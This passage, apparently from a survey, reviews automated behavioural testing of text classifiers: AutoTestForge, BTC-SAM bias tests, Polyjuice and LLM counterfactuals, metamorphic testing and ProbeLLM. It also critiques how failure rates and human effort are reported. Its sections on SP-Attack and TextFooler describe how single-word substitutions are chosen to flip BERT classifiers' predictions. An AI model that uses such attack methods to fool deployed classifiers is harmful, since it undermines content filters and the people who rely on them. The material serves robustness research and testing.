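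The final vote removes only the tests that all five classifiers pass, so it keeps a test even if all five predict a different label. For example, if 50 of 1,000 tests with two possible labels are wrongly labelled, and the five classifiers are independent and 90% accurate, all five pass about 561 of the 950 correctly labelled tests. AutoTestForge drops those 561 and keeps the other 389, along with practically all of the 50 wrongly labelled tests, so the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 11%.

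The filter also raises the failure rate. If one of the voters is the target model, it appears to fail 140 of the 1,000 tests, or 14%. Of these, 95 are real failures and 45 are right answers to wrongly labelled tests. The filter keeps all 140 but only 439 tests in total, so the failure rate rises to 32% although the number of failures is unchanged.

### Reading AutoTestForge's failure rates

Xing and colleagues report an average failure rate of 30.89% on sentiment, compared with 15.97% for CheckList, 17.75% for TestAug and 8.88% for three ordinary datasets. On sentence pairs, the figures are 34.58%, 17.83%, 15.90% and 23.13%. The four target models for each task are small fine-tuned models, and two of the four were also voters. This table compares CheckList's results with AutoTestForge's for the same human-written templates:

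| Target model | Also a voter | CheckList, % failed | AutoTestForge, % failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: DistilBERT | No | 28.72 | 33.91 |
| Sentiment: ALBERT | No | 17.02 | 34.17 |
| Sentiment: BERT | Yes | 13.29 | 31.08 |
| Sentiment: RoBERTa | Yes | 4.83 | 29.30 |
| Pairs: ALBERT | No | 32.58 | 35.39 |
| Pairs: BERT | No | 25.86 | 39.23 |
| Pairs: RoBERTa | Yes | 8.75 | 33.66 |
| Pairs: XLNet | Yes | 4.14 | 39.01 |

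The failure rate rose by an average of 26 percentage points for the voters and 10 for the other models. The experiment doesn't show whether the filter caused this difference. Attacks that push every model towards a similar failure rate would also produce it, because the voters started with lower rates.

The attacks seem to account for many of the failures. The DistilBERT sentiment model failed on more than half of the attacked sentences in most cases, but its failure rates on the fairness tests and ordinary typos were relatively low. A high overall failure rate therefore doesn't mean that the generator found many new weaknesses.

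The main comparison also overstates the results for templates written by LLMs, because for each target model it uses whichever of the three generators produced the highest failure rate. Averaging over the generators lowers the rates for the fully automatic suites from 31.5% to 25.7% on sentiment and from 34.0% to 30.0% on pairs. The averaged rates are still well above CheckList's.

Xing and colleagues conclude that LLMs write better test templates than human experts, reporting failure rates about 13 points higher on sentiment and 9 points higher on pairs before any extension. The sentiment figure appears to be a copying error, since the same four values are also reported for extended suites. The LLMs' own templates had average failure rates of 18.3% on sentiment and 18.6% on pairs across the three generators, compared with 16.0% and 17.8% for the human templates. These differences are small,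 and wrong labels could explain part of them.

Nobody appears to have read a sample of the finished tests to measure how many were valid. Xing and colleagues instead used an Nvidia classifier that rates writing quality. It rated 0.7% of the fully automatic sentiment tests as low quality before AutoTestForge extended them and 31.9% afterwards. Some decline is expected because AutoTestForge adds typos on purpose. But the ratings don't show whether the expected labels are right, since a sentence's label can be right or wrong however well it is written.

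The results for GPT-4o make the missing check more worrying. GPT-4o failed 2.16% of the sentiment tests from the human-written templates before AutoTestForge extended them, and 37.38% afterwards. It wasn't a voter, so the filter didn't select directly for its errors. The attacks may have confused it, or many of the labels may be wrong. Reading a hundred of these failures would help determine which explanation is right.

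Xing and colleagues compare the few minutes AutoTestForge needs with the time Bhatt's annotators spent writing templates by hand, but this comparison covers only the writing. People still have to choose the task, labels, capabilities, setting and voters, and find out what the failures have in common. The published failure rates don't help much with that last step, because they are broken down by target model and type of extension but not by sentence structure. For example, they can't show whether a classifier has trouble with a negative question answered by "no".

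### BTC-SAM and paired identity tests

AutoTestForge's fairness tests keep the expected label of the sentence they modify, so they can inherit its mistakes. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, avoid this by testing whether a sentiment model treats social groups alike. The tester enters a type of bias, the groups to compare and a number of topics, such as "5 [race] [Black, Asian]". The rest is up to the generator, which was GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 8B:

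1. It lists stereotypes or typical associations for each group, such as "athlete" or "engineer".
2. It writes sentences that combine a group with one of these ideas, such as "The Asian engineer won the prestigious award for his groundbreaking research in robotics."
3. It rewrites each sentence for the other groups. Here it changes only "Asian" to "Black".
4. It produces variations with different words, different grammar or different subjects, then rewrites these for the other groups too.

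Between 78% and 93% of the sentences from step 2 were positive, so one of the prompts in step 4 is a request for two variations that keep the sentiment and two that reverse it.

A test fails if the target model gives any two versions different labels, or scores that differ by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As in CheckList's invariance tests, the tester only has to know that both engineer sentences should get the same label, not which label is right.

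This removes the need for a sentiment label, but the test is valid only if the versions differ in nothing but the group and changing the group doesn't legitimately change the sentiment.

### When more than the identity changes

BTC-SAM automatically catches one kind of invalid test. If a sentence doesn't mention the group, rewriting it for another group should leave it unchanged, so BTC-SAM discards any sentence whose versions are identical. This removed many sentences in which the generator had misunderstood "straight", such as one about a boy who "went straight to the court" to play basketball.

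The filter can't detect when the generator changes too much. One version of a sentence has a blind student making "tactile" paintings, while the other has an autistic student making "vibrant" ones. "Vibrant" is more positive, so a model could reasonably score the two differently. In another test, a Sunday school teacher with a Bible became a "Friday school" teacher with a Quran, although Kardkovács and colleagues know of no such institution.

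The researchers report that the filter removed 1,279 tests, or 17.61% of the total, which implies that about 6,000 were left. Two of them checked the remaining tests and rejected another 635, which would be roughly one in ten. These numbers are uncertain, because the paper gives a total of 2,248 rejected tests, but 1,279 and 635 add up to only 1,914.

Some invalid tests also appear in the published examples of bias. Kardkovács and colleagues list a pair of sentences about a halal deli among the tests that revealed bias in more than one model. One sentence places the deli in New York and praises its biryani, and the other places it in Manhattan and praises its soup, but neither changes the religion. In its discussion of errors, the paper cites the New York sentence as a failed attempt to represent a Christian identity.

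### Comparison with earlier bias tests

Kardkovács and colleagues ran BTC-SAM's GPT-3.5 tests and three earlier test sets on 14 publicly available models. The Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC) uses handwritten templates, CrowS-Pairs contains sentences from crowd workers, and BiasTestGPT has an LLM write sentences from lists of groups and associated terms. These are the average failure rates:

| Type of bias | EEC, % | CrowS-Pairs, % | BiasTestGPT, % | BTC-SAM, % |
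|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 4.7 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Race | 7.2 | 12.9 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| Age | – | 13.1 | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Nationality | – | 11.2 | – | 14.4 |
| Religion | – | 12.2 | – | 17.0 |
| Disability | – | 31.4 | – | 20.5 |
| Sexual orientation | – | 20.0 | – | 17.2 |

BTC-SAM covers five types of bias that the EEC doesn't. The generator could extend the method to new types without being given examples, since the prompts contained none for age, disability or sexual orientation.

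The higher failure rates are harder to interpret because a BTC-SAM test has more chances to fail. It has four versions on average, and it fails if any two of them get different results. Four versions make six pairs, whereas tests in the EEC and CrowS-Pairs have only one pair each. The gender tests are the fairest comparison because they have just two versions, "he" and "she". On those tests, BTC-SAM's failure rate is only 1.1 percentage points higher than the EEC's.

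BTC-SAM's lead over the EEC on race may not exist. The paper's summary gives rates of 11.2% for BTC-SAM and 7.2% for the EEC, but the paper's results for individual models give the EEC an average of about 12.2%.

The choice of target models also affects what counts as bias. Three of the 14 models classify emotions, so a change from "joy" to "admiration" is a failure even though both are positive. Three more were built for financial text, and another is based on a language model for Spanish.

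BTC-SAM's sentences are more varied than the EEC's. Its 5,898 tests contain 5,693 different words, while the EEC's 4,320 tests contain 135, though CrowS-Pairs has about twice as many different words per test as BTC-SAM. Kardkovács and colleagues also describe their sentences as natural, partly because they average 22 words compared with 7 in the EEC. Length is poor evidence of naturalness, however, and they themselves criticise a sentence in which a coach admires a "lesbian player" for excelling in sports, because her sexual orientation is irrelevant.

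Rewriting the sentences revealed some additional differences. One model treated "he" and "she" alike in a sentence about someone immersed in coding, but not after the generator rearranged it to begin "Immersed in coding". On average, each target model passed the original version but failed the rewritten one in about 51 of the 3,575 tests with new wording (1.4%) and 8 of the 873 with new grammar (0.9%). Some of these failures would happen by chance, because small changes in wording can push a score difference past 0.2.

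Kardkovács and colleagues recommend that people inspect the generated tests and not rely on BTC-SAM as the only measure of bias. The tester also has to decide which groups to include, since the comparison can't reveal unequal treatment of a group that was left out. To retrain the model on a failed pair, someone has to supply the sentiment label, because the test shows only that the two outputs differ.

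## Rewriting existing sentences until the classifier errs

BTC-SAM changes the social group that a sentence mentions. Other methods can edit any part of a sentence whose correct label is already known, to produce either an adversarial example or a counterfactual.

An adversarial example keeps the original sentence's meaning but changes the classifier's output. "The soup was lovely" and "The soup was delightful" are both positive, so a classifier that labels only one of them positive has made a mistake. A counterfactual changes the meaning just enough to change the correct label. "The soup was bland" is negative, so a classifier that still labels it positive is wrong.

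In both cases, the expected label is wrong if the edit doesn't have its intended effect, for example when a supposed synonym changes the sentiment or a supposed reversal leaves it unchanged.

### Polyjuice and its control codes

In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences to produce counterfactuals. Eight control codes set the kind of edit, such as adding a negation, changing a quantity or inserting a phrase. The tester can also mark where the edit should go. For example, Polyjuice rewrites "It is great for kids" as "It is not great for kids" and "It is great for no one".

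Polyjuice doesn't know which edits matter for a task, so people have to label the results. Crowd workers gave between 40% and 63% of the rewrites the same label as the original, depending on the task. (Wu and colleagues call these counterfactuals too.) The researchers tested classifiers on the rest:

| Task | Accuracy on originals, % | Accuracy on rewrites with a new label, % |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8 | 84.9 |
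| NLI | 91.6 | 72.3 |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5 | 75.3 |

Since people set the labels, these drops are fairly good evidence of real weaknesses. The workers spent a median of 10 seconds on each NLI rewrite, or about 36 seconds per usable one, compared with about two minutes to write one by hand.

Rewriting can also lead to a new type of test. Given "A woman is holding a baby by a window", a RoBERTa model correctly labelled "This woman is looking out the window" as neutral, meaning it might or might not be true. But it labelled "No woman is looking out the window" as a contradiction, meaning it must be false. Wu and colleagues then had Polyjuice negate 895 other sentences that the model had correctly labelled neutral. The model switched to "contradiction" about 43% of the time when the edit added "not" or "n't", and 92.8% when "no" replaced a word such as "a" or "the". Some of these switches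 are correct, so the percentages aren't failure rates, but the difference gives testers a specific construction to examine.

Labelled rewrites can also serve as training data. Training on them clearly lowered the error rate on 11 of 27 CheckList tests for duplicate questions and raised it on two. But in a later comparison, AdaTest's much smaller sets of tests repaired more.

### Prompting an LLM for a minimal edit

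*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fine-tuned generator with a prompt to a general LLM. The simple version of the prompt gives the text, the classifier's label and a different label, and asks for the smallest changes to the text that would turn the first label into the second. In the guided version, the LLM first lists the words that led to the classifier's label, then changes as few of them as possible. Neither version includes examples.

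The target models were DistilBERT classifiers for film reviews (IMDB), news topics (AG News) and NLI (SNLI). This table gives the label flip score, the percentage of rewrites that changed the classifier's prediction. The last column measures the edits to the film reviews in characters, relative to the length of the text.

| Generator and prompt | IMDB, % flipped | AG News, % flipped | SNLI, % flipped | Size of edits, IMDB |
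|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, guided | 78.5 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 13% |
| GPT-4, guided | 97.2 | 82.4 | 73.6 | 14% |
| GPT-4o, simple | 99.6 | 90.1 | 79.4 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple | 100.0 | 66.6 | 51.4 | 64% |
| Polyjuice | 96.9 | 72.6 | 95.8 | 88% |

GPT-4o-mini's perfect score on film reviews came from rewriting most of the text. GPT-4 did almost as well with much smaller edits.

These scores don't measure how often the correct label changed, because the rewrites were checked only with the classifier under test. When GPT-4 tries to turn a positive review into a negative one, the classifier is wrong to keep its prediction if the review really became negative, and wrong to change it if the review is still positive. A score near 100% could therefore mean that the classifier recognised every real reversal, or that it also reacted to some edits that didn't change the correct label. GPT-3.5's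 low score on SNLI could be due to GPT-3.5's rewrites or to DistilBERT's errors.

The score does suit the paper's other purpose, which is to explain a prediction by showing what would have changed it.

### How often the correct label changes

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had people label such rewrites. Five open LLMs edited texts using Bhattacharjee's method, and native English speakers labelled 45 rewrites per LLM and dataset. They judged that the label had changed in an average of 55% of the film reviews (42% to 67%, depending on the LLM). The average was 73% for news topics and 100% for NLI.

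Wang and colleagues also ran BERT classifiers fine-tuned for each task, which makes it possible to compare a typical target model with people. These are the results for one of the LLMs, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Label changed according to people, % | Label changed according to BERT, % |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62 | 85 |
| News topics | 80 | 35 |
| NLI | 100 | 66 |

If the people were right, BERT changed its prediction for many reviews whose sentiment had stayed the same, and kept the old topic for many news stories whose topic had changed. One story about an email scam against a police fraud chief was edited to make the target Manchester United's ticketing director. The intended new label is sports, but the old label, science and technology, would arguably still be reasonable.

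The human labels may also be unreliable. According to them, every NLI edit by every LLM succeeded, which is hard to believe, and the researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the participants. Random answers would produce a changed label 50% of the time for two sentiments and 75% of the time for four topics, which is close to the human averages. The participants agreed with each other too often to have been answering at random (a kappa of 0.55), but not often enough to show that their labels are reliable. All seven models that judged Qwen2.5-7B's edited film reviews assigned a changed label to 84% to 88% of them, so either the participants missed many real reversals or the models share a mistake.

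The true rate for sentiment is therefore uncertain, but asking an LLM to reverse a label doesn't guarantee that it will. Fine-tuned classifiers were also among the judges that agreed least with people, which is another reason not to use the target model to check whether an edit worked. *iFlip* (2026) gives the generator feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, so that it can revise its edits over several rounds. This may change more predictions, but some of the edits could exploit the classifier's mistakes without changing the correct label.

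### Harder texts with the same label

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also asked LLMs for small edits that would make a text more challenging but keep its label. They did not check whether the label still applied. On SNLI, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the originals to 80.6% on GPT-4o's rewrites, 73.0% on GPT-4's, 57.4% on GPT-3.5's and 48.6% on Llama 2 13B's.

The weakest generators probably changed the correct label by accident more often, rather than writing better tests. If DistilBERT were as accurate on GPT-3.5's rewrites as on the originals, wrong labels on about 36% of the rewrites would explain the whole drop in measured accuracy. The film review results fit this explanation, because DistilBERT scored higher on GPT-4o's rewrites (95.4%) than on the originals (93.4%). A better generator may keep the label more reliably, but its tests can be too easy to reveal any weaknesses.

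### Changing a single word

In *Single Word Change Is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2025) looked for adversarial examples that differ from the original by one word. Inserting "online", for instance, repeatedly made a classifier mistake business news for technology news.

In this study, a program substitutes words in a sentence. A sentence encoder of the same kind as Sentence-BERT measures how similar the two versions are, and BERT estimates how fluent the new one is. No LLM writes the sentences or answers a question about their meaning, but two descriptions of the study differ from this. In the MIT article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) says that an LLM judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. According to the paper's introduction, LLMs construct the sentences.

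The attack, called SP-Attack, works as follows:

1. The program estimates the flip capability of every word in the classifier's vocabulary. This is the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction changes when that word replaces another word somewhere in the text.
2. It takes the 50 words with the highest values and tries them at different positions in a new text.
3. From the versions that change the prediction, it picks the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency. The attack counts as successful if the similarity is above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum.

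Measuring flip capability exactly took 197 GPU hours for a BERT news classifier and 115 for a BERT film-review classifier. The program therefore decides which substitutions to try first using the classifier's gradients, which indicate how its output responds to small changes in the input.

Xu and colleagues report that the top 0.1% of the vocabulary of about 30,000 words, or about 30 words, could change the prediction for as many as 38.7% of news texts and 49.4% of film reviews. This is different from Chandler's claim that these words account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. The average word could flip 16.2% of the reviews, so thirty words each three times as powerful would account for only about 0.3% of all possible reversals.

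Flip capability also doesn't account for meaning. Replacing "great" with "awful" should change a classifier's prediction, but it counts the same as a substitution that preserves the meaning. SP-Attack's success rates are more informative because a rewrite must also meet the similarity requirement to count as a success.

Xu and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on texts with substituted words, choosing many of the substitutions to be especially likely to cause errors. They call this SP-Defense. The table gives SP-Attack's success rate against BERT, with training on random substitutions for comparison:

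| Dataset | Before, % | Random substitutions, % | SP-Defense, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 82.7 | 66.2 | 33.7 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.5 | 84.2 | 61.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 82.1 | 77.9 | 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 | 89.2 | 64.4 |

The average reduction was 30.4 percentage points for BERT and 21.2 for DistilBERT, and accuracy on ordinary text usually fell by less than one point. Chandler reports a drop from 66% to 33.7%, but the 66% is for the classifier trained on random substitutions. Even after SP-Defense, changing one word could fool BERT on most of the film reviews.

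The retraining keeps the old label after every substitution, without checking whether the label is still correct. After retraining on the MR reviews, BERT kept the same prediction for 99.8% of the possible combinations of a word and a training text. That may be too stable, since some of those words reverse the sentiment. Tests on counterfactuals, texts edited so that the correct label changes, would show whether the classifier had learned to ignore such words, but the experiments measured only accuracy and resistance to attacks.

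Turning a list of powerful words into a list of test types also takes more work. "Online" suggests an obvious weakness to test for, but other words may have nothing in common. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) likewise found it easier to generate successful attacks than attacks of a new category, and at most 5% of attempts were both successful and of a new category.

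### Did the sentence keep its meaning?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether adversarial examples keep the original's meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until the classifier errs. Human judges scored each altered text 1 if it was similar to the original, 0.5 if the similarity was ambiguous and 0 if it was dissimilar. The average score was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for natural language inference.

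*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues that researchers should ask people directly whether a change preserved a sentence's meaning, instead of asking whether the two sentences are similar. Sentences that differ by a word or two look similar even if the change reverses their meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had people judge individual word substitutions from four attack methods. From these judgements and a probabilistic analysis, they concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve the meaning.

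That result is not as bad for behavioural testing as it sounds, because a test only needs the label to stay correct. If a review of a comedy becomes an equally enthusiastic review of a drama, the meaning has changed but the sentiment hasn't. Human checks find that rewriting preserves the label much more often than the meaning. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), synonym substitutions left the sentiment unchanged in 85% of the original sentences, but in only 71% of those where the substitution made the classifier err. Selecting for errors therefore seems to select for bad substitutions too, much as sorting by failure score does in AdaTest.

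Xu and colleagues also asked people whether the original label still applied to the rewritten sentences. Multiplying the share of sentences where it did by each attack's success rate against BERT gives a rough estimate of how often each attack caused a real failure. CLARE, like TextFooler, can change several words.

| Texts and attack | Reported success, % | Label still correct, % | Estimated real failures, % |
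|---|---|---|---|
| News, TextFooler | 65.2 | 80 | 52 |
| News, CLARE | 84.4 | 82 | 69 |
| News, SP-Attack | 82.7 | 87 | 72 |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 72.4 | 69 | 50 |
| Film reviews, CLARE | 90.0 | 83 | 75 |
| Film reviews, SP-Attack | 93.5 | 93 | 87 |

If the texts people checked were typical, the estimates suggest that many invalid tests pass automatic similarity checks, but also that the classifiers' weakness is real.

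Whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning is sometimes a matter of opinion. In *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give an example in which ChatGPT's classification switched from negative to positive after "hope" replaced "want" and "discussions" replaced "debates". They say the meaning did not change, but both new words are slightly more favourable. A fairer check would ask people to label the altered text without seeing the original, which could influence their answer.

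## How much human work each method needs

Every method so far needs some human work, even if people only choose which groups to compare or judge whether a rewritten sentence kept its label. The table divides each method into the four jobs and lists the human time or labels used to produce its published results.

| Method | Names the test type | Writes instances | Sets the expected label | Checks validity | Human time or labels |
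|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList | Person, from a list of capabilities | Templates and word lists | Person, once per template | Person | 2 hours per participant; 5 to 7 templates an hour in Bhatt's study |
| AdaTest | Person | GPT-3 | Person, mostly through the topic | Person | 8 minutes per topic (experts), 10 (non-experts) |
| AdaTest++ | Person, with ideas from GPT-3 | GPT-3 and person | Person | Person | 30 minutes per participant |
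| Weaver | Generator proposes, person selects | Generator | Person | Person | 25 minutes per model |
| TestAug | Existing suite | GPT-3 | Existing suite | Filter trained on human labels | At least 3,000 labels (estimate) |
| GPT-HateCheck | Existing suite | GPT-3.5 | Existing suite | NLI model, with handwritten claims | 951 messages rated afterwards |
| CoDev | Person | GPT-3 | Person | Person | 5 to 7 rounds per participant |
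| TDG | Clustering, then a person | GPT-3 | Local model proposes, person corrects | Person | 90 minutes per cluster, 18 hours in all |
| SynthEval | Person, after reading disagreements | LLaMA 2, then templates | Person, once per template | Person | Not measured |
| AutoTestForge | Generator | Generators | Generator | Vote of five classifiers | Not measured |
| BTC-SAM | Person picks groups and topics | Generator | None needed | Filter, then two people | About 6,000 tests checked |

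The "existing suite" entries leave out a lot of earlier human work. HateCheck's annotators made about 19,500 judgements (five for each of 3,901 messages) before anyone gave its test types to a generator.

He et al. describe the human effort in TDG as "minimal" and say this makes it more efficient than earlier methods that keep a person involved. But they don't compare how long the methods take or report how many sentences their participants labelled in those 18 hours.

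The amount of human work CoDev needs depends on what the classifier has already learned. In Khani and Ribeiro's design, adding a concept can mean more labelling for the earlier ones, so the tenth concept could take more work than the first, even if it is no harder.

### Why the published rates don't give a ranking

*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* compares AdaTest++'s rate of 0.83 failures a minute with 0.6 to 2 for AdaTest and 0.2 to 0.5 for CheckList. The CheckList figure looks like a mistake. In the two-hour study by Ribeiro and colleagues, the three groups averaged 2.2 to 6.2 serious bugs per person, or 0.02 to 0.05 a minute, which is a tenth of the quoted rate.

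The comparison would still be unfair with the decimal point moved. That study counted each failing test type as one bug, and a test type in the group with templates had 198 instances on average. The AdaTest studies counted each failing sentence. The two hours also included the instructions, whereas the AdaTest++ rate leaves out 20 minutes of training.

AdaTest's experts received a topic and sample tests, whereas the AdaTest++ participants who tested the question-answering bot spent part of their half hour deciding what to test. The survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* reports that AdaTest makes users "5-10 times more effective" at finding bugs, but doesn't mention that the figure applies to testing within a topic the experimenters had chosen.

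The tester may affect how many failures are found as much as the tool does. AdaTest++ users with more experience of AI found more failures in the question-answering task, but not in the sentiment task. Each task had only three people, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. Still, the results suggest that a comparison between tools should have the same people use both, as the AdaTest and Weaver experiments did.

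The results for TDG and SynthEval are in other units. TDG's participants spent 15 hours on MNLI and raised overall accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. That was about eight more correct answers on the evaluation set, but it would be 1,600 in a million similar inputs, so the hours per corrected answer depend on how many inputs are counted. SynthEval's annotators found 12 sentiment patterns, but nobody recorded how long that took.

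### Person-minutes per distinct valid failure

A fairer measure would be the total human time per distinct weakness demonstrated by valid tests. Ten sentences that the model gets wrong for the same reason would count as one weakness. The time should include setting up the method, searching, checking the tests and working out which failures have the same cause.

All the numbers in this example are invented:

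| | Interactive tool | Automatic generator |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, minutes | 10 | 60 |
| Searching, minutes | 30 | 0 |
| Failing tests reported | 40 | 2,000 |
| Tests that a second person checks | 40 | 100 |
| Checking at 12 seconds each, minutes | 8 | 20 |
| Valid failures among those checked | 32 | 60 |
| Grouping the failures, minutes | 0 (done while searching) | 10 |
| Distinct weaknesses | 4 | 5 |
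| **Person-minutes per distinct valid failure** | **48 / 4 = 12** | **90 / 5 = 18** |

The generator reports 50 times as many failing tests, and nobody spends time searching for them, so its number of failures per minute of searching would be infinite. But each weakness it reveals requires 50% more human time.

The order changes if a team tests ten models with the same topics and the same generated suite. If each model yields as many weaknesses as the first, the interactive tool takes 10 + 10 × 38 = 390 minutes to find 40 weaknesses, or just under 10 minutes each. The generator takes 60 + 10 × 30 = 360 minutes to find 50, or about 7 minutes each. Studies should report set-up time separately, because readers can't work this out from a total alone.

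Of the studies covered so far, the Polyjuice study comes closest to giving the necessary figures. Its crowd workers spent about 36 seconds per usable NLI rewrite, and the classifier got 27.7% of the rewrites with a new label wrong. That suggests roughly two minutes of labelling per failing sentence. Nobody counted how many distinct weaknesses those sentences represent, which is harder to measure because people can reasonably disagree about whether two failures have the same cause.

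### Failure rates on selected tests and in use

A method that finds weaknesses with little human work is still a poor guide to how often a classifier goes wrong in practice. Suppose the classifier gets 90% of the instances of some template wrong, but only one real input in 10,000 fits that template. This weakness adds 0.9 × 0.0001, or 0.009 percentage points, to the overall error rate. A construction that the classifier gets wrong only 5% of the time, but that occurs in a fifth of all inputs, adds one percentage point, more than a hundred times as much.

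In general, the error rate in use is the sum, over all kinds of input, of

(share of real inputs of that kind) × (failure rate on real inputs of that kind).

Behavioural tests give no information about the first factor, and they often exaggerate the second. AdaTest and CoDev are designed to find sentences that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Templates don't select sentences by the model's output, but people usually write them for cases where they expect the model to fail. BERT failed 74.0% of CheckList's hardest negation sentences but only 8.5% of the SST-2 examples that contain negation, most of which presumably have a simpler structure.

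To estimate the first factor, a developer can look for the construction in a random sample of real inputs. If one input in 10,000 contains it, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten examples. If 30,000 random inputs contain none, the true share is probably below one in 10,000, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about three divided by the sample size. A text search is enough to find a fixed phrase such as "I was wrong", but for irony, somebody has to read the sample or trust another model to recognise it.

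A failure that affects a tiny share of inputs can still cause many errors. On a service with Roblox's 6.1 billion messages a day, the template above would account for about 550,000 wrong outputs daily. Some rare failures are worth fixing however few errors they cause, such as a hate speech filter removing posts that condemn hate.

### How far a model can do the checking

If a model could reliably set the labels and reject invalid tests, most of the human time in the table would be unnecessary. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often automatically flagged failures are real. Metamorphic tests, such as CheckList's invariance tests, compare a model's outputs on related inputs. The researchers collected 191 such comparisons from 44 papers and implemented 36 of the comparisons. They tested three LLMs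 (GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2) on sentiment analysis, NLI, question answering and naming the relation between two entities.

Ordinary software made the simple edits, such as typos, and Hermes 2 made the more complex ones, such as paraphrases. Of about 561,000 tests, 18% failed. The researchers divided 967 of the failures (937 in their introduction) among themselves and judged 62% to be real. At that rate, a tester has to read about 1.6 flagged failures to find a real one. The false alarm rate of 38% is within the range found in 15 earlier studies of the technique, 0% to 57%.

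The rewriting step caused the most false alarms, by changing the text too much or too little. For example, it misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Others came from comparing outputs, for example when the software didn't recognise two ways of saying that the answer is unknown. Comparing outputs caused few or no false alarms in sentiment analysis and NLI because their outputs are scores or fixed labels, so it should rarely cause them for small classifiers either.

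Rerunning failed tests doesn't reliably separate real failures from false alarms. LLMs can give different outputs to the same input, so Cho and colleagues ran each failing test ten times in total. Only 21% of the real failures recurred in every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty rewriting. A tester who kept only the failures that always recur would therefore keep a larger share of these false alarms than of the real failures. A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same output every time, so rerunning its tests doesn't help identify false alarms either.

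Although comparing outputs saves the work of labeling, it also misses many errors. In 29% of the NLI tests, the model's answer to the original text was wrong according to the dataset, but the comparison flagged only about a fifth of those tests. It missed the rest because the model's answers were consistent.

Hermes 2 is an old model, and a current one would probably rewrite text more faithfully. But newer generators also have problems, such as the poor messages in SEAHateCheck (2026) and the overly easy questions that Gill and colleagues found in 2025. Having several models check the output doesn't fully solve this either, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes.

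### ProbeLLM: when the target is an LLM

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates all four jobs for target models that are themselves LLMs. These models answer questions on any subject, so their answers aren't limited to a short list of labels. The target may also be as accurate as the generator, so the generator needs another way to find the right answers. ProbeLLM lets the generator search the web and run Python code, while the target has to answer without these tools.

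The search starts with benchmark questions that the target got wrong, and continues as follows:

1. ProbeLLM chooses between two strategies. "Macro" looks for new subjects, and "Micro" explores variations on a known failure.
2. Within the chosen strategy, it selects an earlier question to build on.
3. The generator, usually GPT-5.2, writes a new question and works out a reference answer. For Macro, its prompt contains representative earlier questions and a request for a different subject. For Micro, it changes details of the selected question.
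4. The target answers, and GPT-5.2 judges whether the answer matches the reference.
5. ProbeLLM updates its record of which questions led to failures.

This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method of deciding which branches of a tree are worth exploring further. In steps 1 and 2, ProbeLLM selects the branch *v* below *u* with the highest value of

*E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)),

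where *N* is the number of times the search has tried a branch, *E* is the number of failures that resulted, and β sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the search has passed through *u* 20 times. One branch has produced 6 failures in 10 attempts, so its value is 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. Another has produced 1 failure in 2 attempts, so its value is 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. ProbeLLM tries the second branch, although its failure rate so far is lower, because two attempts are too few to estimate that rate well.

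The 12 target models failed 31% to 90% of the 100 new questions for each of five benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark. Because the search builds on earlier failures, these percentages, like AdaTest's, don't estimate how often the models would fail in use.

Failure rates also depend on which model generates the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 56% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model. Huang and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that ProbeLLM works with different generators. Another possible explanation is that Llama got more of the reference answers wrong, so more correct answers were marked as failures.

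### Grouping the failures and checking them

ProbeLLM then names the test types. GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure, and software groups failures whose questions and error descriptions are similar. An LLM then describes each group's weakness and its limits, using a few typical failures and some at the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the target answered correctly. SynthEval's annotators did this by reading, without a comparable set of successes.

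Five annotators, four of them doctoral students and all with a background in computer science, checked samples from each stage:

| What the annotators checked | Result |
|---|---|
| The question is answerable | 93.6% |
| The question is unambiguous | 96.4% |
| The reference answer is correct | 93.6% |
| The judge's verdict agrees with theirs | 100% |
| They can spot a failure from another group among five | 93.3% (chance: 20%) |
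| The description is faithful, specific and useful (1 to 5) | 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 |

These are good results, but the paper doesn't report how many items the annotators checked or which generator wrote them. The judge's perfect score is plausible, since it only has to compare an answer with a reference. If the reference is wrong, the judge will still grade against it.

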